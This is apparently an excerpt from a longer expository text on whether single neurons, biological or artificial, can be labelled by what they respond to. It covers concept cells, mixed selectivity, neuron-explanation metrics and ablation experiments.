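Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve for *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Most earlier experimenters had flashed spots of light at the retina, but this group used a magnet to move objects in front of the frog. They sorted nearly all the fibres into four types. Some responded to an edge that came into view and stayed there, some to any moving edge, some to dimming light, and some to small, dark, rounded objects.

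The fibres that responded best to small dark objects became famous. Such a fibre fired when an object smaller than its receptive field entered the field, stopped, and then moved about. It did not respond to a moving photograph of grass and flowers, but fired if a fly-sized object moved in front of the photograph. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The name suits a frog's life, since frogs hunt small moving things and ignore dead flies. In the experiment, though, the fibres responded to an object on a magnet. They are tuned to small dark moving objects in any setting, so the word "bug" is accurate only where most such objects are bugs. Like the law that current flows whenever a light switch is on, the description holds only under certain conditions.

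Horace Barlow had suggested in 1953 that some cells in the frog's retina act as fly detectors. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) he proposed five "dogmas", which he admitted were speculative:

1. To understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller.
2. Sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.
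3. The features that trigger sensory neurons match patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings, through experience as well as development.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. A high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its feature is present.

Barlow's main reason was that recordings had shown single neurons to be much more sensitive and selective than expected. Physiologists had tended to think that each cell was unreliable and that only averages over many cells mattered. But some single sensory cells were nearly as sensitive as the whole animal, and some cells further along the visual pathway ignored almost everything except one kind of pattern. If neurons become more selective at each stage, fewer of them will be active at once. As evidence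 that experience influences what cells respond to, he could cite kittens raised seeing stripes of only one orientation, whose visual cells came to prefer that orientation.

Barlow thought that a few active "cardinal" cells, out of a larger number, together stand for everything a person sees at one moment. He rejected the idea of a single "pontifical" cell on which the whole visual scene would converge.

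### Concept cells

The best-known evidence that some neurons are about as specific as words comes from recordings in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures started. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and pressed a key to report whether each picture contained a face.

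The researchers first showed each patient roughly 90 different pictures. In later sessions, they showed several new views of whatever had produced a response. They recorded 993 units in these later sessions, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were small clusters of neurons that they couldn't separate. They counted a response when a unit's firing exceeded its average baseline by at least five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

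Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit responded to a person rather than a particular photograph by measuring how well its firing separated all the pictures of that person from the rest. To pass, the separation had to be better than for random groupings of the same pictures. Fifty-one units passed, 38 of them for individual people. One neuron responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to other celebrities, and barely to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so the common factor in these images is the person they refer to.

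Neuroscientists often call such neurons concept cells. A *grandmother cell*, in the strict sense, would respond only to one's grandmother, and would perhaps be the only neuron that does. The recordings don't show that a neuron responds to only one thing, or that it is the only neuron that responds to that thing.

More than one cell very likely responds to Aniston. The 132 responsive units made up 13.3% of the sample, and each responded to about 2.8% of the pictures, so an average picture activated about 0.37% of all the units. In a region of 100 million neurons, that would be 370,000 cells. This figure is rough, because the later sessions favoured pictures that had already evoked responses, and electrodes tend to miss cells that hardly ever fire. But if ten neurons in 100 million responded to Aniston, an experimenter who recorded from 1,000 would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding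 any of them.

The cell probably responds to other things too. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things, a neuron responds to 40 of them, and an experimenter shows 100 of the 10,000 at random, the neuron will respond to 0.4 of those shown on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly one response is 27% and the chance of at least one is 33%. So about four in five of the neurons that respond at all will appear to respond to only one thing, although each responds to 40. The Aniston neuron turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well.

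### The population reply

Yuste uses a similar argument about luck against the idea that single neurons are the brain's functional units. If researchers recording one cell at a time can find one neuron among hundreds of thousands or millions that responds to a particular face, he thinks it more likely that large populations represent the face. But this argument can't distinguish between a population of 370,000 neurons that are each a good indicator of Aniston and one whose cells mean very little until they are combined.

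His other reasons bear more directly on what one cell contributes. A neuron's function might lie in when it fires relative to other neurons, or even in its not firing, and a list of the stimuli that make it fire would leave this out. Much of the brain's activity also occurs without any stimulus. And if a typical pyramidal cell receives inputs from tens of thousands of other cells and sends output to as many, any one cell may be dispensable.

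Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) made the population view more precise in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects shown one after the other. In one task the monkeys had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again, and in the other they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of task and objects, a property called *mixed selectivity*.

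Rigotti and colleagues then altered the recorded responses so that no neuron's average firing differed between the two tasks. This in effect removed every neuron that a traditional analysis would have called task-selective. A computer program could still identify the task from the population's responses.

Two imaginary neurons show how this is possible. There are two tasks and two objects, and 1 stands for firing:

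| Task | Object | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | A | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise | B | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | A | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | B | 1 | 0 |

Neurons P and Q each fire on half the trials of each task, so neither alone is selective for the task. But the task is recognition when both fire or both stay silent, and recall when only one fires. The information is in the *population code*, the joint activity of the neurons. Reading the task from P and Q requires computing XOR, which takes more than a single threshold unit.

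Mixed selectivity can make the next step easier when the average differences are left in. For example, a threshold unit that receives only x₁ and x₂ can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules on two binary inputs. If it also receives x₁ AND x₂ from the half-adder's AND neuron, it can compute all 16, including XOR. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign yes or no to 24 conditions. If every neuron's response were just a sum of separate effects of the task, the first object and the second object, a threshold unit could compute at most about 780,000 of these. With enough varied mixed selectivity, it can compute them all.

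Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded population came close to this maximum on trials the monkeys got right. On error trials the activity was less varied, mainly because the nonlinear mixing was weaker. This suggests the monkeys needed the mixing, though the weaker mixing could also be a side effect of whatever made them fail, such as poor attention.

Neuron Q's tuning can be described, since it prefers object B during recognition and object A during recall. With more task variables, such descriptions get longer and harder to establish, because the experimenter has to vary each one to see its effect. An experimenter who tested only recognition would record an ordinary preference for object B.

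### Recording across the whole brain

For most of this field's history, an experimenter chose a brain area, lowered an electrode and looked for cells that responded to something. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, turning a wheel to bring a striped image to the centre of a screen. They recorded 621,733 units, although only about 75,000 met their standard for a well-isolated neuron.

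Responses to the image began in the visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were widespread too. This makes it harder to infer a neuron's role from its tuning. Suppose a mouse turns the wheel correctly on 80% of trials, and a neuron fires only before leftward turns. The neuron will fire on 80% of trials whose image calls for a left turn and 20% of trials whose image calls for a right turn. Someone who sorted trials only by image would call it a visual neuron. Sorting by both image and movement would reveal the mistake, but only if the mouse makes enough errors.

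### Labels for artificial neurons

Recording is much easier in an artificial network, because researchers can read every activation exactly and test as many inputs as they like. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units. They studied image-recognising networks in which each unit applies the same weights at every position, producing a map of activations across the picture. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

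For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the pixels that people had labelled for each concept. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that was both active and labelled, divided by the area that was active, labelled or both. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because an active area and a labelled area of the same size would have an IoU of 0.04 if less than 8% of each overlapped the other.

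They also rotated a layer's units at random, much like the 45-degree rotation of h₁ and h₂. The rotated units carried the same information, but far fewer of them matched a concept. This is some evidence that the network used its privileged basis, and that the labels depended on which directions were tested.

*Zoom In* describes a neuron that is hard to describe with a single label. The neuron, called 4e:55, is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers searched for artificial images that excited it, they got cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property, such as a shape or a shine, common to them all. Superposition is one possible reason a network would have such a neuron.

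The same essay tried to show that some other neurons really do detect curves. It didn't rely on tuning alone, and few neuron labels have as much evidence. The researchers tested the neurons with photographs and drawn curves, read the incoming weights to see how the network builds a curve detector, looked at what later neurons do with its output, and set the weights of a curve detector by hand.

### A dog neuron that fires mostly at other things

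Even a strong response to one thing can give a misleading picture of what a unit usually responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of pictures of dogs and on 2% of other pictures, and dogs are in 1% of pictures. Among 10,000 pictures there are 100 with dogs, and the neuron fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. So the share of its firing that is to dogs is

90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

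An experimenter who used equal numbers of dog pictures and other pictures would get a very different impression of the same neuron:

| Measure | Dogs in 1% of pictures | Dogs in 50% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dog pictures that make it fire | 90% | 90% |
| Share of its firing that is to dogs | 31% | 98% |
| IoU between firing and dogs | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between firing and dogs | 0.52 | 0.88 |
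| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 94% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the 90% of dog pictures on which the neuron fires and the 98% of other pictures on which it stays silent. It doesn't change with the number of dog pictures, so it doesn't show that most of the neuron's firing is to other pictures.

This example treats the neuron as either firing or silent. If its responses to dogs were also stronger, a higher threshold might keep 80% of the dogs and only 0.1% of the other pictures. Dogs would then account for about 89% of the remaining activity (80 out of 89.9). A researcher who looked only at the most strongly activating pictures would see almost only dogs, but later layers would still receive the weaker activations, in proportion to their size.

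Barlow's fifth dogma has the same problem. Whether a dog is likely to be present when the neuron fires depends on how common dogs are, and that can change when the animal moves from a kennel to a forest, even if the neuron responds exactly as before.

### Explanations written by a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to label more neurons than people could label by hand. They gave GPT-4 passages of text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

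The method produced an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Bills and colleagues could not always tell whether GPT-4 had failed to find a good explanation or the neuron didn't have a short one.

Even high scores turned out to be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring explanations. They read each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on all the text that fits and on nothing else, and found high error rates in both directions. They also changed the neurons' activations and found little or no sign that the model behaved as though the described concept had changed. A neuron can fail this second test even if its explanation describes its tuning perfectly, because the model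 might be using other neurons, but that would not account for the errors on the first test.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, worked out why an explanation could do well on one test and badly on another. They expressed 18 scoring methods in the same mathematical form. Each method compares the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with a record of where the concept is present.

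Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the evaluators look only at pictures that activate the neuron and ask whether the explanation fits, "pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal". If they look only at pictures that fit the explanation and ask whether the neuron activates, "pet" is again perfect, but so are "dog" and "cat". IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". (For the dog neuron above, Oikarinen and colleagues would call the 31% "recall" and the 90% "precision". Those names are the other way round if one thinks of the neuron as a detector of dogs.)

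They turned this example into two checks. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels from a correct list of where the concept is present, which made the explanation too narrow. In the other, they added about as many false labels as there were true ones, which made it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases, and they required it to do so for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and among simulated neurons that match a concept exactly.

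Only five scores passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and the area under a precision-recall curve. One practice is to show people a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether the explanation fits. It failed completely because adding false labels never lowered its score. Accuracy failed both checks because, on nearly every input, a rare concept is absent and a rarely active neuron is inactive, which counts as agreement even if the two are unrelated.

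Bills and colleagues had used correlation on a sample in which half the passages were drawn from those that activated the neuron most and the other half were random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this sampling alone made correlation fail the check for explanations that are too broad.

Suppose a concept appears in 0.2% of inputs and a neuron responds to exactly those, but a proposed explanation also covers another 0.2% that the neuron ignores. If evaluators test the explanation on 25 of the inputs that activate the neuron most and 25 random ones, the chance that the random ones include any of the wrongly covered inputs is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 5%. In the other 95% of samples, the broad explanation scores exactly as well as the correct one.

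The researchers also tried the scores on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation with ordinary sampling was best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.66 for correlation with the special sampling and 0.67 for checking only the strongest inputs. However, these units have unusually clear meanings, and passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement for a score. These tests also cover only explanations of a unit's tuning, not of its role.

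### Looking for grandmother cells in a medical model

A neuron can be strongly associated with a concept without being specific to it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) distinguishes these two properties in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner examined 192 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in all, using hospital emergency records with diagnostic codes as the concepts.

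For each concept, they ranked the 2,304 neurons by how much information their activations carried about it. A neuron's surprisal for that concept is −log(rank/2,304), so the top neuron gets log 2,304 ≈ 7.74. Its selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A neuron that ranked first for two concepts and last for all the others would have a selectivity of 0.5 for each of the two, and a perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1 for its one concept.

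The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Its surprisal was 6.13, so it ranked about fifth for this concept. Most neurons showed no marked preference. Knauer and Rodner chose the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks, and only two of the four were statistically significant. They concluded that some neurons are moderately selective but that none was a grandmother cell. A different set of concepts could change these figures, since selectivity is calculated only from the concepts on the list.

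### Calibrating a recording

If a neuron's apparent tuning depends so much on the inputs, researchers need to say exactly which inputs they used and how much the result would change with others. Wilam (2026) proposes a way to do this in *Calibrated concept profiles* and applies it to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The study covers 188 elements of Python, including the "for" that starts a loop.

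To measure how neurons respond to "for" loops, Wilam generates hundreds of short programs containing a loop, with variable names, surrounding code and other details chosen to match their frequencies in a large collection of public Python files. A second set of programs uses the word "for" outside a loop, such as in a comment or a text string. Wilam subtracts a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first to remove its response to the word itself, then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code at that kind of position. This puts all the neurons on one scale. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on loops and 2 on the word alone, with a usual spread of 0.5, scores 2.

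Wilam repeats the whole procedure with freshly generated surroundings and uses the distance between the two resulting lists of scores as a unit of noise. A difference between two concepts means little unless it is well above one unit. For a typical concept, the cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.986. There are also nine checks on the method. One shuffles the labels of the two kinds of program, which should make the result disappear. For the 31 concepts tested this way, the real result was at least seven times as large as nearly all the shuffled ones.

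Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for a concept (7,373 out of 147,456) its carriers. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 5%, while two measurements of the same "for" loops overlapped by 87%. The carriers for "for" in a loop and for "for" in a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) overlapped by only about 25%. The carriers for an indented loop and an unindented one overlapped by 49%, although a programmer would regard these as the same thing. The overlap may be this low because the model receives the two as different tokens.

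Being a carrier for for-loops does not make a neuron a "for-loop neuron", because the average neuron is a carrier for more than eight concepts. The final comparison used 169 concepts, with 5% of neurons assigned to each. For most of the concepts tested, removing the carriers impaired the model's predictions more than removing random neurons did, so the carriers have some role as groups.

The method also doesn't give a tuning that holds for all inputs. Changing the mixture of surroundings moved a typical result by 2.3 noise units, more than twice as much as drawing new programs from the same mixture. With "for" loops, 49% of neurons were sensitive to program length. The proposal makes this dependence visible, which most earlier labels did not, but so far it has been tested on only one small model.

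### Does the brain use the correlation?

Neuroscientists often conclude that a neuron encodes X because its firing varies with X. Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this inference is usually a mistake.

One of his reasons is that the correspondence between firing and stimulus depends on details of the experiment that can't be read from the firing. For example, a visual neuron's firing rate might be proportional to an edge's contrast, reaching 40 spikes a second at full contrast for a vertical edge and 20 for an edge tilted by 30 degrees. A rate of 20 could then mean a vertical edge at half contrast or a tilted edge at full contrast. An experimenter who keeps the contrast fixed can read the orientation from the rate, but the rest of the brain can't count on the contrast being fixed. The dog neuron has the same problem, since its firing means "probably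 a dog" only in a collection with plenty of dogs.

Brette also objects that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what it refers to. Brette compares it to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which people could barely understand until the Rosetta Stone provided the same text in Greek, and the stone helped only those who could read Greek. An experimenter has both the spikes and the stimulus, but the brain has only the spikes. Many sensory neurons also adapt, firing less and less to a constant stimulus. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette asks how a receiving neuron could get information about how far the sender has adapted.

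Brette's remaining objection is that spike counts leave out the timing and effects of individual spikes. Quiroga and colleagues counted spikes from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Neurons respond before such a count is complete, and one with a time constant of 14 ms will have responded many times by then. Brette treats spikes as events that affect other cells when they arrive, in a system full of feedback loops that also run through the animal's movements and surroundings.

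More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the article, and some defended a modest use of the word. Brette (2019) replied to them in *Neural coding*. He reports that Schultz and Gava define the neural code as the rules that relate events in the world to neural activity. He answers that under such a broad definition, the cells that set the heartbeat encode running speed, because they fire faster when an animal runs faster. Schultz and Gava reject that example as an unreasonable analysis, but Brette thinks their definition gives no reason to exclude it.

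De Wit and colleagues agree that too much research is about what an experimenter can decode, and propose asking what the brain could decode. Brette thinks this repeats the mistake, because a brain doesn't need to turn its activity back into a description of the stimulus. Lehky (who built the shape-from-shading network) and Sereno suggest studying whole populations and measuring the similarity between their responses to different stimuli. Brette answers that an outside observer is still the one who notices the similarities.

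Gallistel has a reply that is harder to dismiss, based on animals that navigate by the sun. Because the sun moves across the sky, an animal keeping a fixed compass course has to change its angle to the sun during the day. Gallistel concludes that its brain must subtract one angle from another, and must therefore encode both. Brette thinks this projects a scientist's solution onto the animal. It does seem right that something in the animal must have the same effect as the subtraction, or the animal would go off course by the afternoon. But this doesn't require any neuron to be tuned to either angle, so it supports a claim about the whole system more than one about single cells.

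The objection about hieroglyphs seems weaker when the receiver can learn. Training an artificial network adjusts a neuron's outgoing weights along with the incoming weights that produce its activation. The network can learn a positive weight from the neuron to the "dog" output because that weight reduces the error, without needing a dictionary that translates the activation as "dog". Biological synapses also change with experience, although it is less clear how they would keep up with a sending neuron that adapts within seconds.

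AI researchers have a practical reason to care less about codes. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue that coding is not a sufficient guide for building a system that learns to pursue goals in a changing environment. Brette quotes them as saying that the richest insights have come from studying control, optimisation and learning. Their claim is milder than Brette's, and someone who wants to understand a finished network may still need to know what its neurons respond to.

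Brette's warning against inferring a neuron's role from its tuning still holds, unlike the rest of his argument, and it applies to the Aniston neuron too. He accepts that the coding metaphor is reasonable for the optic nerve, where Lettvin and colleagues made their recordings, because signals from the whole retina have to pass through a limited number of fibres. But he adds that the fibres can equally well be described as part of the frog's reaction to its prey.

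## Experiments that remove or stimulate single units

If a unit's tuning doesn't reveal its role, an experimenter can remove the unit (*ablation*) or force it to be active, and then see how the system's behaviour changes. Unlike a recording, this gives evidence about causes. But the result can be hard to interpret because it depends on the rest of the system as well as on the unit.

### Gregory's radio

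The psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to explain the difficulty in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*. If the radio howls when someone takes out a part, he argued, it doesn't follow that the part was there to suppress howling, because the radio is now a different machine in which every other part works under new conditions. He thought that many neurologists made this mistake when damage to part of the brain produced a symptom.

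A radio usually howls because some of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input. Suppose the amplifier multiplies its input by G, and a fraction k of the output leaks back. A small disturbance of size 1 returns as Gk after one trip around the loop, (Gk)² after two, and so on. With G = 50 and k = 0.01, Gk is 0.5 and the disturbance dies away. If Gk is greater than 1, the disturbance grows into a howl.

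Removing either of two very different parts could cause this. Without the capacitor that stops the signal from leaking back through the power supply, k might rise to 0.04, which makes Gk = 2. Without the resistor that sets the amplifier's gain, G might rise to 200, and again Gk = 2. We can fairly call the capacitor a howl suppressor, since designers do add such capacitors to prevent unwanted feedback, but calling the resistor one would be misleading. So Gregory's argument shows that the howl is not enough evidence for saying "this part suppresses howling", but not that the statement is always false.

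Someone who already has a hypothesis about the circuit can learn much more. When the engineer cuts the feedback path and tries a weak signal, the gain will be 200 if the missing part set the gain, but still 50 if the part only blocked the leak. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also recommend starting with a hypothesis when studying brains and artificial networks. Removing a part can show that the behaviour depends on it somehow, which they call causal relevance. To establish the part's causal role, they recommend that researchers state what operation they think it performs and predict which quantities should change without it and which should not.

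In the fly experiment on T4 cells, suppressing the glutamate receptor made the flies steer badly in response to bright edges but not dark ones. If the suppression had just made them ill, they would probably have steered badly in response to both.

### When two units can do the same job

Removal can also mislead by having no effect. Suppose a task depends on units A and B, and score the system 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Here are two ways the units might be related:

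| Units working | Score if either unit is enough | Score if it takes both units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either unit A or unit B is enough for the ability, removing just one from the intact system changes nothing. An experimenter who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would destroy the ability. If the ability requires both units, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two units together seem to contribute 2 points to a score of only 1.

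Starting with neither unit and adding one gives the opposite impression of its importance. Adding A alone restores the whole ability if either unit is enough, but none of it if both are needed. Stimulating a unit that would otherwise be silent is a similar test, so removal and stimulation can seem to give conflicting evidence about how important a unit is.

One way to combine the two tests is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It is the average of what a unit adds to the score over all the orders in which one could add the units. With two units there are just two orders. If v stands for the score, A's value is

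φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either unit is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so φ_A = ½. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so φ_A is again ½. B also gets ½ in each case. The values always add up to the effect of having all the units, which seems a fair way to share the credit.

But the Shapley value can't tell us whether A and B are substitutes or partners, which is probably what someone trying to understand the circuit most wants to know. A different combination of the same four scores can:

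v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This is −1 if either unit alone is enough and +1 if both are needed. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 units, so researchers can't test every combination in a brain or a large network. They can, however, estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

### Stimulating one neuron in a rat

Experimenters have found that a single neuron can affect a rat's behaviour, even though the rat's cortex contains millions of neurons. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019) describe these findings in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*. Much of this work concerns the barrel cortex, the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers.

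*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which rats were trained to lick when they felt small pulses of current in the barrel cortex. Each pulse excites an unknown number of cells. Once a rat could report weak currents, the experimenters mixed in trials in which a glass pipette beside one neuron made only that neuron fire, typically about 14 times. They compared these with trials without stimulation, since rats sometimes lick for no apparent reason. On average, firing one neuron produced a response in about 5% of trials.

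This effect is too small to measure well in any one cell. Suppose a rat licks on 15% of trials without stimulation and 20% of trials with it. An experimenter would need about 900 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Knauer and Stüttgen point out that animals complete few trials per cell, so these studies average across cells. The results show that single cortical neurons can influence what a rat does, but they reveal little about the influence of any particular neuron.

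The effects do differ between types of cell. Inhibitory neurons had much stronger effects than excitatory ones, which made rats only slightly more likely to respond. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that an excitatory neuron's influence was related to how strongly it fired when a whisker moved, so tuning was some guide to influence in this case. Borst and Houweling suggest that the brain gives extra weight to inhibitory neurons, and to neurons in the deep layers that respond strongly to touch.

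We still can't conclude that these neurons do the same thing when a rat feels something with its whiskers, because the rats had learned to detect artificial pulses and nothing touched their whiskers in the crucial trials. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* points out that in any stimulation experiment, the stimulation may affect behaviour through pathways that the animal doesn't normally use. It also notes that behaviour guided by touch can survive the removal of the whole primary somatosensory cortex, which includes the barrel cortex. Stimulation having an effect when removal has none is consistent with the case in which either of two units is enough. But an animal might also have learned a new way to do the task after the operation.

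The closer a neuron is to the muscles, the easier its effect is to interpret. In the facial nucleus, whose cells connect directly to the whisker muscles, stimulating one cell to fire a single spike can move a whisker. Each further spike causes a very similar twitch after the same delay. Stimulating one pyramidal cell in the motor cortex can produce small rhythmic whisker movements, but the effect of each spike depends on the other spikes around it. One could reasonably say that the facial cell's role is to twitch a whisker, but a similar description of the cortical cell would have to include what the rest of the network was doing.

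To see how a stimulated neuron affects its neighbours, Knauer and Stüttgen also stimulated 17 neurons in two anaesthetised rats while recording from 630 units nearby. Fifty of these units showed a significant change in firing, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Some of the effects were probably real, but nobody can say which. On average, the neighbours fired 0.05 fewer spikes a second during stimulation. If that small drop held across 1,000 neighbours, it would remove about ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, roughly twice as many as the stimulated neuron had gained.

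### Removing one cell from a fish

In smaller nervous systems, researchers can find the same cell in every animal, which makes removal experiments much easier to repeat. The Mauthner cell is a well-known example. A fish has one on each side of its hindbrain, and a single spike in either can start a rapid bend away from danger.

Liu and Fetcho (1999), in *Laser Ablations Reveal Functional Relationships of Segmental Hindbrain Neurons in Zebrafish*, killed Mauthner cells in young zebrafish. The fish then escaped more slowly from a stimulus at the tail, but still escaped quickly from one at the head. The response to the head stimulus slowed only when Liu and Fetcho killed the Mauthner cell together with two similar cells in neighbouring segments.

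If they had tested only the head, they might have decided that the Mauthner cell was unimportant for escape. Tests of the tail alone might have led them to call it the escape neuron. Both results make sense if other cells can stand in for it when the danger is at the head but not when it is at the tail. The cell has a role in escape either way, but the effect of removing it depends on where the danger is.

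### Do selective units matter more?

In artificial networks, researchers can remove each unit in turn and test the rest of the network on thousands of inputs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used this method in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to test whether the most clearly tuned units were also the most important. They studied a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a larger one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

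They measured how selective a unit was for one class with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. If a unit averages 3 for horses and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then removed each unit by fixing its activation at 0, and measured how much the network's error increased.

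Selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing a unit did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network. In the ten-class photograph network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

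Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that this conclusion depended on averaging over all classes. They used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy for waterfalls by 50%.

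The two results are compatible because each class contributes little to the average. A loss of 50 percentage points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal reduced overall accuracy, and found that removing less selective units even tended to reduce it more. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. In the last convolutional layer, more than half the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

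Picking the worst-affected class after the fact exaggerates the damage. Suppose removing a unit made 5% of each class's pictures newly wrong and another 5% newly right, by chance. With 200 test pictures per class, the worst of 365 classes would typically appear to lose about 7 points. A drop of 10 points is therefore weak evidence by itself, although a drop of 50 is strong evidence. The similarity of the affected classes is better evidence. Removing the waterfall unit also harmed recognition of fountains and hot springs, and a random effect would be unlikely to affect such similar classes.

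Cummins's account of function helps explain the disagreement, since "recognises places" and "recognises bedrooms" are different capacities of the network. The bed unit contributes very little to the first and a good deal to the second. Zhou and colleagues also found that classes depended on groups of units. They removed units one at a time, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the top five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

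### What removal can miss about training

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how useful selective units are. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that removing a selective unit slightly improved performance, while removing a non-selective one reduced it. Even so, networks performed best with both kinds. Leavitt and Morcos review other conflicting results in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). For example, Ukita found that removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than removing units that were not.

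They suggest that the conflict may come from relying on the removal of single units. If several units do similar work, removing one can have little effect, as with the two interchangeable units. Even if removal shows that a finished network depends on a unit, it doesn't show whether the network could have learned to do as well without ever developing such a unit. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains, ablation tests a network that was trained with the unit present.

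To find out, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity to the training objective. Networks trained this way could still perform well without most of their usual selectivity. Less selective networks also coped better with natural kinds of damage to images, but they were more easily fooled by images deliberately altered to mislead them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first few passes through the data impaired learning. A selective unit may therefore help a network learn something and become much less important later.

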